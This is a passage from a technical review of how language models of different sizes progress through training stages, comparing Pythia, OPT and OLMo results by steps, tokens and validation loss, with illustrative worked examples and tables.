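The 12B model reaches the stage on half as much data as the smaller model, but uses about 15 times the compute because it has 29 times as many parameters. To use less compute than the smaller model, it would have to reach the stage within about 0.7 billion tokens.

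Xia and colleagues tested OPT checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two solved examples in each prompt. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of steps or tokens, though the comparison by steps unfairly favors some of them because they used larger batches. At equal compute, smaller models were more accurate, except for the 125M model. The curves of accuracy against validation perplexity largely overlapped across model sizes.

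Even when progress is measured on a single axis, such as training tokens, a larger model may not reach every stage sooner by the same factor. If the 410M model reaches two stages at 2 billion and 40 billion tokens, and the 12B model reaches them at 1 billion and 4 billion, the larger model reaches the first stage 2 times faster and the second 10 times faster. No single speed-up factor would align the two training histories, but comparing the models at equal validation loss still could if each stage occurs at the same loss in both.

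### When the n-gram phases begin

During training, a model's predictions go through three phases, following word frequency first and then longer n-grams. In the clearest evidence on timing, Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally enter these phases earlier than smaller ones. All Pythia sizes use the same batch size, so the larger models enter them earlier in both training steps and tokens.

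In Open-GPT2, the 117M model enters the phases before the 345M model. This is only one pair of sizes, less than a factor of three apart, but chance is an unlikely explanation because Michaelov and colleagues used four seeds of each size and the curves barely differed between seeds. Larger models therefore don't always go through the phases sooner, even when trained on the same data.

Training tokens don't explain the timing any better than steps do. Open-GPT2 and Parc, the models trained on OpenWebText, process about 0.5 million tokens per step, compared with 2 million for Pythia. If a phase began after a fixed number of tokens, these models would need about four times as many steps as Pythia to reach it. They generally needed fewer, so the difference in tokens is even larger than the difference in steps.

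One of the Parc models has the same architecture and nominal size as Pythia 160M. If it follows the general pattern and enters the phases in fewer steps, size can't explain the difference, so something in the training setup must affect timing. Any study that compares models differing in both size and training setup could mistake this effect for one of size.

These timings are also approximate because Michaelov and colleagues mostly used checkpoints that each had twice as many training steps as the last. They could place the start of a phase only to within about a factor of two, so they may have missed smaller differences between neighboring model sizes.

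### Learning rate, warmup and batch size

The models in this comparison differ in several training settings at once, and Michaelov and colleagues didn't vary these settings separately. A rough calculation shows how much they could matter. During warmup, the learning rate normally rises in a straight line from zero to its peak. Suppose that a model's progress depends on the sum of the learning rates at all its steps so far. After t steps of a warmup lasting W steps, with peak rate η, that sum is about

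η · t² / (2W)

If reaching a stage takes a total of S, the model gets there at step

t = √(2WS / η)

A stage that comes at step 200 with a warmup of 1,000 steps would come at about step 630 with a warmup of 10,000. Doubling the peak learning rate while keeping the 1,000-step warmup would bring it forward to about step 140. Belrose and colleagues found that a longer warmup had no consistent effect on the shape of the n-gram curves, but this doesn't rule out a shift in their timing.

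The learning rate alone can't explain the pattern in Pythia, where the 12B model's peak rate is about an eighth of the 70M model's. By the formula, the 12B model would take almost three times as long to reach a given stage. It generally reaches it earlier than the 70M model, so some other effect of size must more than make up for its lower learning rate. The same change to each parameter may have a larger effect on the output of a wider network, because more parameters contribute to each result. Developers lower the learning rate for larger models partly for this reason. If they lower it a little too much, the larger model will fall behind, which could explain the reversal in Open-GPT2.

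Whether steps or tokens better measure training progress may depend on what is being learned. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but it still produces only one update. Word frequencies are easy to estimate, since even half a million tokens contain thousands of examples of each common word. Quadrupling the batch should therefore do little to reduce the number of steps before the first phase, which would then come after about four times as many tokens. For rare facts, the number of examples is more likely to be the limit, so tokens should be a better measure.

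Researchers could separate these effects from the effect of size by training models of two sizes with several learning rates, warmups and batch sizes. If the larger model entered the phases first at every reasonable setting, size would be the likely cause. If the learning rate changed which model entered them first, much of the evidence on timing would reflect developers' choice of training settings.

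### Which training text moves a model toward its final state

A different kind of measurement also suggests that smaller Pythia models go through similar stages more slowly. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated how much each training passage moves a model's parameters toward the values they have at the end of training. For one update, the influence is

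influence = (squared distance to the final parameters before the update) − (squared distance after it)

Suppose a model is 10 units from its final parameters. An update of length 1 straight toward them has an influence of 10² − 9² = 19. An update of the same length at a right angle to that direction has an influence of 10² − (10² + 1²) = −1, because it leaves the model farther away.

Nishida and colleagues applied this to six sizes of Pythia, from 70M to 12B, all trained on the data with near-duplicates removed. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled 1,000 passages that the model had trained on in that interval. They ranked the passages by difficulty, measured as perplexity under the fully trained 12B model, and divided them into five equal groups. To compare subjects, they separately sampled 100 passages from each of 26 subject areas.

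In the 1.4B model, the hardest fifth of passages accounted for about 20% of the total influence early in training and about 25% in the middle. The shares of the five difficulty groups then became more equal again. The 410M and 6.9B models followed the same pattern, and the 12B model followed it more weakly. In the 70M and 160M models, the shift toward harder text came only near the end of training.

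The results by subject show a similar delay. In the models with 410M or more parameters, the share of scientific and technical passages among the least influential 5% rose during the first half of training, then fell. In the 70M and 160M models, that share was still rising near the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly, so that training ends before they reach the later ones.

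Average influence is harder to reconcile with a simple delay. It was highest in the middle of training at five of the six sizes, but the 160M model had one peak early and another late. If size only changed the speed of training, the 160M model's curve should be intermediate between those of the 70M and 410M models. The 160M model was also unusual in van der Wal and colleagues' analysis of model weights, where its first two transitions came earlier than those of any other size they studied. Nishida and colleagues tested additional 160M runs only for the results by subject, which were broadly consistent between seeds, so it is unclear whether the two peaks are typical of 160M models or specific to one run.

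The most influential passages also didn't shift between subjects in the same direction at all six model sizes. Influence values tended to be smaller in magnitude for larger models, which Nishida and colleagues think may partly reflect differences in the learning rate.

Influence also depends on where training ends, which is a more basic problem for comparing sizes. When Nishida and colleagues measured the 1.4B model's distance to its checkpoint at step 30,000 instead of its final one, the new ranking of passages had an average correlation of −0.55 with the original. With the checkpoint at step 140,000, the correlation was 0.997. If the 70M model finishes training at an earlier stage than the 12B model, its influence scores measure progress toward that earlier stage, and this difference could explain part of the apparent delay. It would be fairer to measure each model's progress toward a checkpoint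 with the same validation loss.

The scores are also estimates, calculated by assuming a simpler optimizer than the one used for Pythia and treating every passage in an interval as if the model had processed it at the start. Nishida and colleagues checked the effect of the second assumption only in the 70M model, where the estimates had a rank correlation with more exact values of 0.59 early in training and 0.95 late. Distance between parameters doesn't directly measure what a model can predict, so these results are weaker evidence about learning order than token losses would be.

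### Comparing models at equal loss

Validation loss avoids some of the problems with steps and tokens because it measures what training has achieved rather than the amount of training. If each stage occurs at the same loss in models of every size, a developer could use a small model to find that loss, then use the large model's predicted loss curve to estimate how many tokens it needs to reach the stage. This would work only for stages that the small model reaches.

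#### Groups of tokens

Xia and colleagues replotted their OPT results against validation perplexity for the groups of tokens whose perplexity had leveled off, was still falling or was rising in one of the models. The curves for different model sizes largely overlapped, including the rise and later fall in perplexity that larger models show on some tokens. This pattern therefore begins at about the same validation perplexity in each of those models, although they reach that perplexity after different amounts of compute.

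The one exception was the set of tokens chosen because their perplexity rose in the 1.3B model. On these tokens, that model's curve kept rising, while the larger models' curves rose and then fell together. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that models at the same perplexity can differ in unusual cases. Selecting the tokens by their rise in the 1.3B model may also have contributed to the difference.

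The curves overlap partly because validation loss is an average over tokens. If the test set were the whole validation set, the curves would coincide by definition. If Xia and colleagues had instead split the validation set into two equal halves, and two models with the same validation loss had the same average loss on the first half, they would also have the same average loss on the second. Their test tokens came only from books, while the validation set covered several kinds of text, which makes the agreement more informative. But the agreement supports Claim C only for groups of tokens.

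#### Twelve tasks

Evidence from task accuracy avoids most of this circularity, because accuracy isn't part of the validation loss. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with the same tokenizer and architecture on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, six in each language, including general knowledge, reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and mathematics.

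In one experiment, Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted accuracy against training loss, the points for the three sizes fell on the same curve. On the exams and mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the exams, this threshold also appeared when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their tokenizer and training text.

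A second experiment used 28 models with 300M to 6B parameters, trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens and each tested at the end of its training. Their results also fell largely on shared curves. But all 28 models scored close to chance on the four sets of exam and mathematics questions, so their agreement there shows only that none had learned the tasks. The useful evidence from this experiment comes from the other eight sets.

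Du and colleagues also report strong Spearman correlations between loss and accuracy, from −0.80 to −0.996 in the first experiment. Size could still make a difference, because loss falls and accuracy rises as any model trains, and the correlation would be strong even if one size were consistently a few points more accurate at equal loss. A better test would be whether size still helps to predict accuracy once loss is known. Du and colleagues rely mainly on the plots, in which they couldn't distinguish the points for different sizes.

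Du and colleagues' results for two other families, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA, mostly agree. The exception is LLaMA 65B, which did worse than smaller LLaMA models at the same loss during roughly the first 10% of its training. Du and colleagues took the LLaMA numbers from published charts and suspect that smoothing distorted the early points, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

#### Counts of facts

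*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* compares fact learning in just two Pythia models, 70M and 160M. At equal held-out loss, the number of facts they had acquired differed by a median of 2.1 out of 300. When Picozzi aligned the two curves by training step instead, the difference was about three times as large.

That is a large relative improvement, but the difference was already small, at about six facts out of 300. Matching by loss instead of steps reduces it by about four facts, and the two models aren't far apart in size. Picozzi also plotted the 410M model but gave the error only for the smaller pair, and he presents the comparison as descriptive. A similar calculation for the 70M and 410M models would be a stronger test, since their curves could differ more.

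The 70M and 160M models may also know different facts at a given loss, even when they know the same number. They appear to agree on over 90% of facts, but that figure measures whether each model acquires a fact at all, not whether it has done so by a given loss.

### What equal loss can hide

Loss is an average over tokens, so differences in one kind of token can cancel out differences in another. In the invented example below, 90% of tokens are common and 10% are rare.

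| | Loss on common tokens | Loss on rare tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.40 |
| Large model | 2.05 | 5.55 | 2.40 |

The large model gives rare tokens a probability about 1.6 times as high on average (geometric mean). A difference of only 0.05 in loss on common tokens is enough to offset this. If the rare tokens include most names and dates, the two models could have learned quite different numbers of facts at the same overall loss. Xia and colleagues found that OPT models with equal validation perplexity differ on some text, as the next section describes.

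Models at equal loss also differ in their training. A large model reaches a small model's final loss early in training, when it has processed less text and its learning rate is usually still high. The small model has trained on each repeated passage more times, and its learning rate has usually fallen, which by itself lowers the loss. A difference between the two models could therefore come from repeated exposure or learning rate instead of size. Du and colleagues' second experiment reduces the learning-rate problem because each of the 28 models completed its own schedule. The models' intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend but were more scattered.

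The relationship between loss and task accuracy can also be irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

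This finding does less damage to Claim C than to the prediction of a large model's accuracy. Prediction requires a curve that researchers can extend beyond the small models' losses. Claim C requires only that different sizes follow the same curve where their losses overlap, even if it rises and falls. Lourie and colleagues accept that models with the same loss tend to perform similarly, whatever their size. But tasks with no trend can't provide evidence for Claim C, because if accuracy doesn't change during training, the curves will overlap on any axis.

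Lourie and colleagues also show that the choice of validation text can change the result. They compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a task of choosing the most plausible continuation of a description. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve of performance against loss. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to perform much better at equal loss. On a set of conversational questions, changing the validation text reversed which group appeared better.

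These comparisons are between training collections, not model sizes. Using a shared collection removes the most obvious source of such reversals, but the same problem could still arise between sizes. If a larger model improves faster on code than on ordinary prose, a smaller model with the same loss on prose will have a different loss on code, and the measured timing of a stage will depend on which loss the researchers use. Repeating the comparison with several kinds of validation text would show how much this affects Pythia or OPT.

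The range of losses also affects the comparison. On one set of yes-or-no questions, models of up to 1B parameters from a second study showed no trend because their losses were too similar. Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses, did show one. If two model sizes share only a narrow range of losses, their curves may appear to coincide because neither changes much within that range.

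The PolyPythias runs would allow a more direct test for individual tokens. Researchers could take 70M and 160M checkpoints with the same validation loss, correlate their losses on the same tokens, and compare the result with the correlation between two 160M runs at that loss. If the two correlations were about equal, the test would provide little evidence that size affects predictions beyond its effect on overall loss. A clearly lower correlation between sizes would mean that the smaller model isn't just an earlier version of the larger one.

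## Where larger and smaller models diverge

Training histories of two model sizes can differ in three ways. The small model can stop learning before it has learned everything the large one learns. The two models can learn the same items in a different order. The same text can also become more probable in one model and less probable in the other. In the invented example below, p, q and r are tokens.

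| Difference | Small model | Large model | Shared order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Learns p, then q, never r | Learns p, then q, then r | Yes, for p and q |
| Swapped order | Learns p, then q, then r | Learns q, then p, then r | No |
| Opposite directions | p becomes steadily more probable | p becomes steadily less probable | No |

Stopping early is compatible with Claim A (the same order). It can explain why a small model doesn't learn facts that exceed its capacity, and why its list lacks most of the memorized passages that are missing from it. Swaps and opposite directions contradict a shared order, but other effects are easily mistaken for them. An apparent swap may be no larger than the difference between two seeds. If a passage is becoming less probable in a large model while a small model is still improving on it, the large model may have improved on it earlier.

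### Rare words

By the end of training, models of different sizes differ most on rare words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* tracks this difference in the eight Pythia sizes from 70M to 12B. The test texts, about 121,000 words in total, came from four collections that psychologists use to study reading. The researchers divided the words into five groups by frequency.

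Models of every size improved mainly on the most frequent words until step 256, or about 0.5 billion training tokens, and then began to improve on rarer ones. Model size made no clear difference to the losses until step 1,000. From step 2,000 onward, the smaller models improved more slowly and the larger ones reached lower losses. At the end of training, the difference in loss between sizes increased with each rarer frequency group.

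Models of all sizes move from frequent words to rare ones, but small models make less progress on the rare ones, so they seem to follow the same order as larger models and stop earlier. The evidence is coarse because each group's result is an average over thousands of words, and the study has no measurements between step 8,000 and the final step, 143,000.

Two words could also swap places in the learning order if larger models speed up learning more for rare words than for common ones. For example, a large model might learn a rare surname much sooner than a small model does, but a common verb only slightly sooner.

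### Skills in a different order

The most detailed comparison of learning orders between sizes covers skills rather than tokens. Liu and colleagues tested 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. A simple task might be copying a string, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". Most composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", chain simple ones together. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, with the simple skills before the combinations.

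The models generally learned copying and simple pronoun questions first, then changes of case, word forms and translation, and finally harder and multistep tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a composite task no earlier than its parts, but in 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in three before both.

In the main comparison, a task counts as learned when a model reaches 80% accuracy on it, and a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, is added. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlations range from 0.64 to 0.93 and average 0.81. The table gives the correlations for pairs within a family under the 80% criterion and four others. The averages for the other four criteria exclude Pythia 2.8B, so they cover 36 pairs.

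| Task counts as learned at | All pairs, average | OLMo 2: 7B, 13B | OLMo 2: 1B, 7B | OLMo 2: 1B, 13B | Pythia: 410M, 1.4B | Pythia: 1.4B, 12B | Pythia: 410M, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 80%, three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
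| 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

#### Does agreement fall as the size gap grows?

For these sizes, agreement on learning order mostly falls as the gap in model size grows. Whatever the criterion, the two sizes farthest apart in each family agree least, apart from one near tie in OLMo 2. Pythia 2.8B is an exception. Its order has a correlation of only 0.77 with that of the 1.4B model, which is half its size, but 0.91 with that of the 12B model. The 410M model also agrees less with the 2.8B model (0.72) than with the 12B model (0.79). Across the nine same-family pairs in the main comparison, the rank correlation between size ratio and agreement is about −0.5, which is only suggestive because the pairs involve just seven models.

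Comparisons across model families also suggest that size affects learning order. OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B trained on different data, yet their learning orders have a correlation of 0.92. The correlation between OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B, which belong to the same family, is only 0.72.

Agreement can fall even when two models learn tasks in the same order, because Liu and colleagues place all the tasks that a model never learns in a tie for last. Suppose that a large model learns ten tasks, and a small one learns only the first two, in the same order. The correlation is then 0.70. If the small model learns the first five, it is 0.94. Smaller models learning fewer tasks could therefore explain much of the drop in agreement between distant sizes. Correlations over only the tasks that both models learned would settle this, but Liu and colleagues don't report them. They also note that training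 was somewhat unstable in OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 12B, the largest model in each family, and they had only one run of each.

#### What the relative thresholds add

When the threshold is relative to each model's best score, the average correlation falls to about 0.5. The two lowest correlations, 0.085 and 0.077, are both between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models, which can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task.

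That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but they can overstate the correlation by counting agreement about tasks that neither model learns. A relative threshold removes most of this agreement. For tasks that both models learn, the true correlation could therefore be below 0.81.

The drop is also uneven. At 50% of each model's best, the correlations between the three Pythia sizes are still 0.75 to 0.87. Their shared data order is probably not the main reason, because Amber, a 7B model from another family trained on different data, correlates with them almost as strongly (0.70 to 0.76).

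### Text that the smallest model favors

Xia and colleagues looked for text that small OPT models predict better than large ones, and at first failed to find any. They replaced 20% to 100% of the tokens in film subtitles with random ones, but larger models still had lower perplexity, even when every token was random. Larger models also had lower perplexity on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

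They then generated suitable text from the models themselves. At each position, they subtracted the 30B model's probability for every possible next token from the 125M model's probability:

score(token) = p₁₂₅ₘ(token) − p₃₀ᵦ(token)

They discarded tokens with negative scores and rescaled the remaining scores to add up to 1. The invented probabilities below cover only some of the possible next words after "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that".

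| Next word | 125M model | 30B model | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | discarded |
| "great" | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| "long" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Both models assign the highest probability to "bad", but the procedure picks "great" because the small model's probability exceeds the large one's by the most for that word. Xia and colleagues gave the real models the first five tokens of validation documents and used the procedure to generate 50 more. One document began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all", and the procedure continued it with "that great". The texts were grammatical and mostly fluent, but their meaning was odd or had little connection to the real world.

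On these texts, the perplexity of the finished models rose with size. The texts were generated to produce this difference between the 125M and 30B models, but the same trend appeared in the other OPT sizes, which were not used to generate them. It also appeared in the GPT-Neo models, an EleutherAI family trained on different data, so the pattern extends beyond the two models used for generation.

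#### Improving first, then turning away

During training, the 125M model kept getting better at predicting the generated texts, while the larger models mostly got worse. The 1.3B model improved at first and then got worse. Xia and colleagues conclude that models of every size first get better at predicting such text, and that the larger ones later get worse at it while the 125M model doesn't get past the first stage.

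Models of every size almost certainly improve early in training, even though the larger models' curves don't show it. Learning word frequencies and grammar makes any fluent sentence, even one that makes little sense, far more probable than it was before training. The model learns later which words fit the meaning, and then moves probability from "great" to "bad". The larger models' first checkpoints come after more training tokens than the 1.3B model's, so the early improvement was probably over by then.

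Xia and colleagues also plotted the curves against validation perplexity, and the model sizes still diverged on these texts, so the difference is not just that the 125M model stops early. The sizes also diverged on text generated by the reverse subtraction, which favors the 30B model. The curves largely aligned on text generated from either model alone or from the sum of their probabilities. A large model with the same overall loss as a small one therefore already makes somewhat different predictions, which counts against the strict form of Claim C (coinciding trajectories).

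The experiment provides less evidence about Claim A. "Great" was never the correct next token in a real document, so when its probability falls, the larger models are getting better at ordinary text rather than forgetting anything. Two models could differ in this way and still learn the tokens of real documents in the same order.

### Tasks on which larger models get worse

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found a similar pattern in task scores. They tested eight sizes of Pythia on 12 multiple-choice tasks, at eight checkpoints from 4 billion to 300 billion training tokens. For each task, they fitted a regression:

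accuracy = a · log(parameters) + b · log(tokens) + c · log(parameters) · log(tokens)

with all variables on a common scale. A negative c means that the effect of further training becomes less favorable as models get larger. On five tasks, all three coefficients were negative and statistically significant. Accuracy on these tasks fell with size and with training, and it fell fastest in the largest models. The table gives the t-statistic for c, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values beyond about −2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

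| Task | What the right answer requires | t for c |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several right answers | Favoring true statements over common misconceptions | −12.0 |
| Memo Trap | Ending a famous quotation with a different word, as instructed | −9.7 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Breaking a repeated pattern, as instructed | −6.4 |
| TruthfulQA, one right answer | Favoring the true statement over common misconceptions | −3.0 |
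| Hindsight Neglect | Judging a bet by its odds and not by its outcome | −2.9 |

The 12B model got worse on three other tasks. One was repeating a text without correcting its mistakes. The 12B model had been among the best at this before its accuracy dropped, and no smaller model showed the same decline. On questions containing a negation, by contrast, c was positive.

A model's score on a task can fall because the model has learned more. In Memo Trap, for example, the model has to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". The better it has learned the proverb, the more probability it gives to "fonder", and the more likely it is to fail. In ordinary text, where "fonder" is correct, the same change lowers the loss. The task scores of two model sizes can therefore move in opposite directions even while both models get better at predicting the same tokens in ordinary text.

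Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks where researchers had already found larger models do worse, so their results don't show how common the pattern is. They also had only one run per model size.

#### Are these later stages?

One possible explanation for such findings is that small models would behave the same way if they progressed far enough. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that each task may have its own threshold of model size and training beyond which accuracy starts to fall. They cite tests by McKenzie and colleagues on Anthropic models of 2 million to 52 billion parameters. On three tasks without a clear trend in Pythia, accuracy began to fall only in the 13B and 52B models. OPT's predictions of some tokens get worse and then recover, which also fits this explanation, since the largest models get furthest through that sequence.

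Newer work on n-grams also supports the view that small models stay closer to word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that this may be because small models lack the capacity for more complex relations between words.

Almost any difference between two models could count as a stage that the smaller one hasn't reached, so this explanation can only be tested over the range of losses that both models cover. If it is right, the two models should make the same predictions at equal loss within that range. OPT models do so for most groups of tokens, but not on the generated text. Michaelov and Bergen didn't compare their models at equal loss.

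### Small models that deteriorate late in training

Some small models get worse at prediction overall during training, which is hard to explain by saying that they haven't yet reached a stage that larger models have. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile and found that it rose late in training in models of up to 410M parameters. The table compares the best and final checkpoints of the 160M model.

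| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| Perplexity on Lambada (lower is better) | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| Accuracy on Lambada | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Accuracy on StoryCloze | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Accuracy on SciQ | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Godey and colleagues also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and training tokens, to the larger Pythia models. The small models' final losses were on average 8% worse than the formula predicted. Their best checkpoints were only about 4% worse, and some gap was expected there because the learning rate was still falling.

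The suggested cause is the model's width. A language model of width d represents each context as a list of d numbers, which its output layer turns into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens. If d is too small, no output layer can produce the right probabilities in every context, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. To find out when this limit matters, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models and trained new output layers of limited rank (the number of independent dimensions). Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. Pythia's 70M, 160M and 410M models have widths of 512, 768 and 1,024, while the 1B model has a width of 2,048.

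The weights of the output layer also changed at about the time performance fell. In models below 410M, they had been spreading increasingly evenly over the available dimensions, then abruptly became concentrated in a few. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish the cause. A model's width doesn't change during training, so it explains why a narrow model reaches a limit better than it explains why the model then gets worse. In Elgaar and Amiri's more recent runs, sorting the training data kept a measure of this saturation lower in small models, so width isn't the only influence.

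Training length may also explain why smaller models deteriorate. All Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 160M model and 25 for the 12B model. A larger model might also deteriorate if it trained for as long relative to its size, but Pythia doesn't include a larger model trained for that long.

The deterioration causes two problems for comparisons of learning order. First, researchers who look only at the 160M model's final checkpoint will count tokens it learned and then lost as never learned, which affects tests of Claim B (nested sets). Second, because validation loss falls and then rises, the model passes through the same loss twice, possibly with different predictions. Comparisons at equal loss should therefore stop at the 160M model's best checkpoint.

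### Competition between tokens

Small models also differ from large ones in how much progress on some tokens costs them on others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained six models of 14M to 472M parameters and found that the loss falls quickly at first, then slows abruptly after about 5,000 steps. From then on, the loss at step T is roughly

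L(T) ≈ L₀ · (t₀ / T)^r

where t₀ and L₀ are the step and the loss at which the slowdown occurs, and r is the rate of improvement afterward. The last column of the table is calculated from r.

| Model | Loss at slowdown | r | Fall in loss when training steps double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| 78M | 3.38 | 0.020 | 1.4% |
| 472M | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.3% |
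| OLMo 7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 3.6% |

Larger models slow down at a lower loss and then keep improving faster. To explain the slowdown, Mircea and colleagues measured how far changes in the losses of individual tokens cancel out:

interference = 1 − |sum of all changes| / (sum of their sizes)

If one token's loss falls by 0.6 and another's rises by 0.5, the net change is 0.1 out of a total of 1.1. The other 91% cancels out, so the interference is 0.91. During the slowdown, interference rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which means that tokens that got worse went from cancelling a third of the gains on other tokens to cancelling about 90%. This rise alone made overall progress ten times slower. The changes also became smaller on average, but that slowed progress by a factor of only 1.5.

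Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and trace it to updates in which different tokens pull the same parameters in opposite directions. After the slowdown, the larger models had less interference, probably because they have more parameters on which the tokens don't conflict. The slowdown also appears in the OLMo 1B and 7B models, so it isn't confined to very small ones.

By step 32, the larger models already had most of the advantage they would have at the slowdown. The 472M model's loss at that step was about 0.35 lower than the 78M model's. This conflicts with the Pythia results on word frequency, where model size made no clear difference before step 1,000. One possible reason is that the larger Pythia models used lower learning rates, which could have slowed their learning at the start.

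High interference makes individual learning times less reliable in small models. If most gains on some tokens worsen predictions for others, a token can pass a threshold at one checkpoint and fall back below it at the next. This fits the finding by Fehlauer and colleagues that runs of the smallest Pythia models barely become more alike late in training, even as their loss falls.

Interference could also produce exceptions to Claim B, if a small model retains a token that a larger one forgets. But Mircea and colleagues report only total interference, not which tokens improve and which get worse. If the same tokens get worse in every run of a small model, the competition is a consistent effect of size and could change the learning order. If the tokens differ from seed to seed, many apparent swaps in order between a small and a large model are noise.
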